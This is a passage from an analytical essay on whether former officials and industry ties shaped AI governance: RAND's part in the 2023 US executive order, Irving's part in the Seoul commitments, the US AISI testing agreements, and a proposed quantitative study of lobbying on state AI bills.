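In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to tell the government about the training, the model's protection against theft, and the results of its safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government, had played a key role in drafting the order. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped.

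RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House until 2022, as had Jeff Alstott, one of its senior researchers. They were therefore advising an administration they had recently left. Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until December 2023, and RAND received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for AI fellows in Congress. (Kevin Wei was a fellow at RAND when his team published its interviews, so RAND was close to the research on industry influence as well.)

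Nobody has shown that Anthropic gained from Matheny's position. The order's reporting requirement would have applied to Anthropic's largest models as it did to OpenAI's. Such a requirement can help a large company by burdening smaller rivals, but in 2023 no small company could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

This is the strongest of the four cases because insiders confirmed that RAND took part, and Politico linked RAND's advice to particular provisions, including the reporting rules. There is moderate evidence that RAND changed the details of the order. The evidence would be strong if a RAND memo contained wording that later appeared in the order but not in anyone else's proposals.

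The evidence that the order's reporting rules depended on RAND is weak. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies had already promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models and would share information about risks with governments. Researchers outside RAND had proposed using the amount of computing power to decide which models needed oversight. Officials already worried about dangerous models would also naturally ask for advice from former colleagues who shared the worry. If RAND had been unavailable, they could have found similar advice at a university or another think tank.

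Campaign spending by the AI industry is easier to rule out as a cause, because Leading the Future, the political committee that has raised more than $140 million from AI investors and executives, did not exist until August 2025.

Whatever RAND achieved did not last long. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Geoffrey Irving and the Seoul commitments

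Irving himself makes a much smaller claim about his part in the Seoul commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to decide what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Irving had joined UK AISI the month before. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first few days there, someone asked him to comment on the wording to make sure the technical details were right.

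Technical wording can matter a great deal. A promise to test models "before release", for example, would not cover a model that a company used only internally, and someone from DeepMind would be more likely than a diplomat to notice this. But Irving does not say whether he changed anything.

There is little reason to doubt that he was asked. He had a motive to make the work sound important, since he was writing partly to persuade other researchers to take his job, but a story invented for that purpose would probably have been more impressive.

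The evidence that Irving affected the result is weak. By the time of the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy that tied safety measures to their models' dangerous abilities, so the basic idea of the commitments came from the companies. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had worried that voluntary company policies would set the agenda for regulation in this way. UK AISI also had other technical staff who could have checked the wording. The commitments would almost certainly exist without Irving, though perhaps with one or two errors.

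### The American testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, under Elizabeth Kelly, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements survived even though almost everything around them later changed, which suggests that they did not depend heavily on her.

When Kelly left the institute in early February 2025, Insurance Journal reported that the new administration's plans for it were unclear. The administration renegotiated the agreements, which it could easily have dropped when it turned the institute into CAISI that June, and in 2026 it signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The scheme also continued through the quick changes of director in 2026.

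This is fairly good evidence that the agreements did not depend on any particular director. The case is similar to the studies of lobbyists who lost their senator, except that here the agreements continued after the director left.

It is much weaker evidence about who got the agreements signed. The first director of an institute may be essential at the beginning and unnecessary later. Kelly or her colleague Paul Christiano, who had ties to both companies, may have won their trust when someone else would have failed.

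But a competent director with no ties to Anthropic would probably have got an agreement too, because the companies had good reasons to sign. They had promised outside testing in 2023, and several had agreed at Britain's AI summit that November that governments should help test new models before release. The government's testers also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies can't easily learn elsewhere. And a company that volunteers for testing can argue that Congress doesn't need to require it.

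Kelly later joined Anthropic, so one might suspect she had given it easy terms. Comparing its agreement with the one she signed with OpenAI at the same time is an unusually good way to check, because she did not go to work for OpenAI. The government announced the same kind of access for both companies. If the full texts gave Anthropic more control over what the institute could publish, for example, that would be a reason for suspicion, though Anthropic might have bargained harder.

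The change of administration seems to have mattered more than any change of director. The Trump administration rewrote the agreements to fit its own priorities, and the reported order to stop publishing test results came from the White House. Even when a director negotiates access to a model, the president's staff can decide what the public learns from it.

### A study that could do better

Each of these cases concerns one decision or one set of agreements, so the same thing might have happened anyway. A better study would need to compare hundreds of decisions, some with a former official involved and some without.

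American state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and legislatures publish successive versions of each bill. AI companies often ask for specific changes in letters and public testimony. Researchers could therefore record which changes a company asked for and whether the next version of the bill included them.

Researchers would also need to know whom the companies had hired. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) cites Amakudata, a dataset of revolving-door hires in Japan. An American version could combine lobbyists' registrations with online CVs to identify people who had worked for a legislator, a committee or a governor. State records would show each company's spending on lobbying and campaigns.

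The natural comparison is between states where a company hired a former official and similar states where it did not, before and after the hire:

effect of the hire = change in success rate where the company hired − change where it did not

Suppose a company gets 20% of the changes it asks for in every state. It then hires a former aide in some of those states, and the share rises to 32% there and 26% in the others. The hiring would account for 6 percentage points of the 12-point rise. The other 6 points would reflect something that helped the company in every state, such as a change in public opinion.

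The effect of a hire is hard to separate from the rest of a company's lobbying. A company that expects a fight over a bill in New York will probably hire a well-connected New Yorker, send more lobbyists and give more to campaigns, all in the same month. Researchers can adjust for visible spending, but not for how much effort the company's executives are making.

Term limits offer a way around this. In some states, legislators have to leave after a fixed number of years, on a date unrelated to an AI company's plans. Researchers could check whether a company's success in a state falls when the legislator its lobbyist used to work for has to leave, much as earlier studies did with lobbyists' fees.

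The people judging whether a company got what it wanted should not know whom it had hired, because they might see influence where they expect it. They should also answer narrow questions, such as whether the new version of the text contains a particular exemption. The readers in Birhane and colleagues' study might have agreed with each other more often if they had been looking for a changed sentence instead of a "capture mechanism".

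The study would need about 540 requests in each of four groups (before and after, with and without a hire) to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% that happened only where companies had hired. In practice it would need more, because requests about the same bill tend to succeed or fail together. Pooling several dozen companies over four or five years might provide enough requests.

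It would still miss requests that companies make in private, where a former official's contacts may help most. It would also reveal little about UK AISI or the American testing centre, which make too few decisions for statistics to be much use. Process tracing is probably the best method available for them, and governments could make it far easier by keeping every draft of an agreement, recording who proposed each change, and releasing these records after a few years. A historian could then quickly check whether the text that companies accepted in Seoul included any of Irving's wording.
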